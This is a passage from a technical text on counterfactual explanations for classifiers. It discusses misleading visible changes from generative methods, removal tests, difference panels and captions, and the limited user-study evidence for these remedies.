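Generative methods can also cause the opposite error, where a reader credits a visible change with an effect it didn't have. Suppose a face scores −1.0 on a smile classifier, and the counterfactual has a new mouth, slightly different hair and a brighter background, which add 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2 to bring the score to +1.5. The new mouth alone would raise the score to +1.0, so only that change was necessary. The counterfactual passes the removal test, but a reader might conclude that the classifier judges smiles by hair.

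Some of these changes come from the compression itself. In the example of the misread 6, the classifier gave the original image a probability of 0.15 for the correct digit. Encoding and regenerating the image raised this to 0.27 before any search, which is 29% of the total gain in log-odds. The generator also changed the profile, eyes or hair of some of the faces. A fairer comparison would show the counterfactual next to the regenerated image, provided the classifier assigns the regenerated image to the same class as the original. The remaining differences would then come from the search.

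The push towards realism can also introduce visible changes that don't explain the prediction. PLACE rewards a counterfactual for being typical of the intended class, even in features that the classifier ignores. Guidance from a robust classifier can add changes that reflect that classifier rather than the one being explained. In an experiment by Väth and colleagues, such guidance visibly altered images even when the network being explained was untrained and its predictions were random.

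A developer can test for unnecessary changes by restoring one visible region at a time and classifying the result. CONFETTI's fourth step does something similar for time series. A partly restored image may look odd, since a smile also moves the cheeks and eyes. A classifier may then respond to the oddness rather than to the missing change.

Removing too much also brings the first problem back, because a counterfactual reduced to the minimum needed to change the prediction lies just past the decision boundary. It would be safer to stop while the counterfactual is still well past the boundary and then repeat the removal test.

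### Showing the reader what changed

When a counterfactual remains sensitive, better presentation can at least prevent readers from drawing the wrong conclusion, for example by plotting the difference between the two series in a separate panel. In the worked example, the series has a range of 4 and the largest change is 0.5, so a difference panel of the same height magnifies the changes eight times. A change of 0.005, which is half a pixel high in the overlay, becomes 4 pixels high.

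A second panel could show only differences between −0.01 and +0.01. If it is 400 pixels high, it magnifies them 200 times, and each of the 148 tiny changes becomes a bar of 100 pixels. The label must include the scale, because a reader who missed it would mistake the bars for large changes. The panel can only supplement the overlay, because the large changes don't fit in it.

Both panels make the tiny changes visible but don't show whether they affect the prediction. To see that, the reader needs a version with only the visible changes, labelled with its predicted class. This version belongs in a separate panel because its line would cover the counterfactual's in an overlay. The caption can give the threshold, the result and the scores: "Changes below 0.25% of the range count as invisible. Without them, the classifier returns to the original class (Sens = 1). The scores are −1.00 for the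 original, +0.07 for the counterfactual and −0.30 for the version with only the visible changes."

*Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim, 2024) describes a tool with an interactive plot where users drag single points of a heartbeat up or down. The original line stays in the background, and the colour of the edited line shows the current prediction, so a user could copy the visible changes from a counterfactual by hand and see at once whether they are enough to change the prediction. A mouse moves in whole pixels, so each edit is large enough to see unless the user zooms in. The tool can also generate a complete series when the user clicks on a map of the data, and that series could differ slightly from the original at every point.

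For images, Goldwasser and Hooker also use separately trained models to list the attributes that changed most, such as makeup or facial hair. The list can point out a change that a viewer would overlook, but it only covers labelled attributes. In one counterfactual for a gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but this was omitted from the list because the dataset has no label for hair length.

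Few of these remedies have support from tests with readers. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people about images from three methods. Participants considered the changes meaningful in 62% of the images from the diffusion method, compared with 48% and 39% for the other two. All three methods explained a robust classifier, so the study didn't test the 30° rule. The researchers also asked how the changes looked rather than what participants had learned about the classifier.

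Marti-Perez and colleagues tested simplification on a language model, GPT-4.1. They showed it four simplified examples of each class and asked it to classify other simplified series. Its answers matched the network's most often, 82% of the time on average, when the series kept about 39% of their points. In almost all the experiments, they matched less often when the series had much more or much less detail. People may respond differently.

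The evidence on interactive tools is less encouraging. Marti-Perez and colleagues mention an earlier tool that let people explore a time series classifier freely, but non-experts in its evaluation couldn't make use of that freedom. The case for difference panels, magnified differences, the labelled visible-only version and captions with τ and Sens rests on calculations from pixels and scores. Experiments are needed to test whether readers notice the stated scale or understand what Sens = 1 means.
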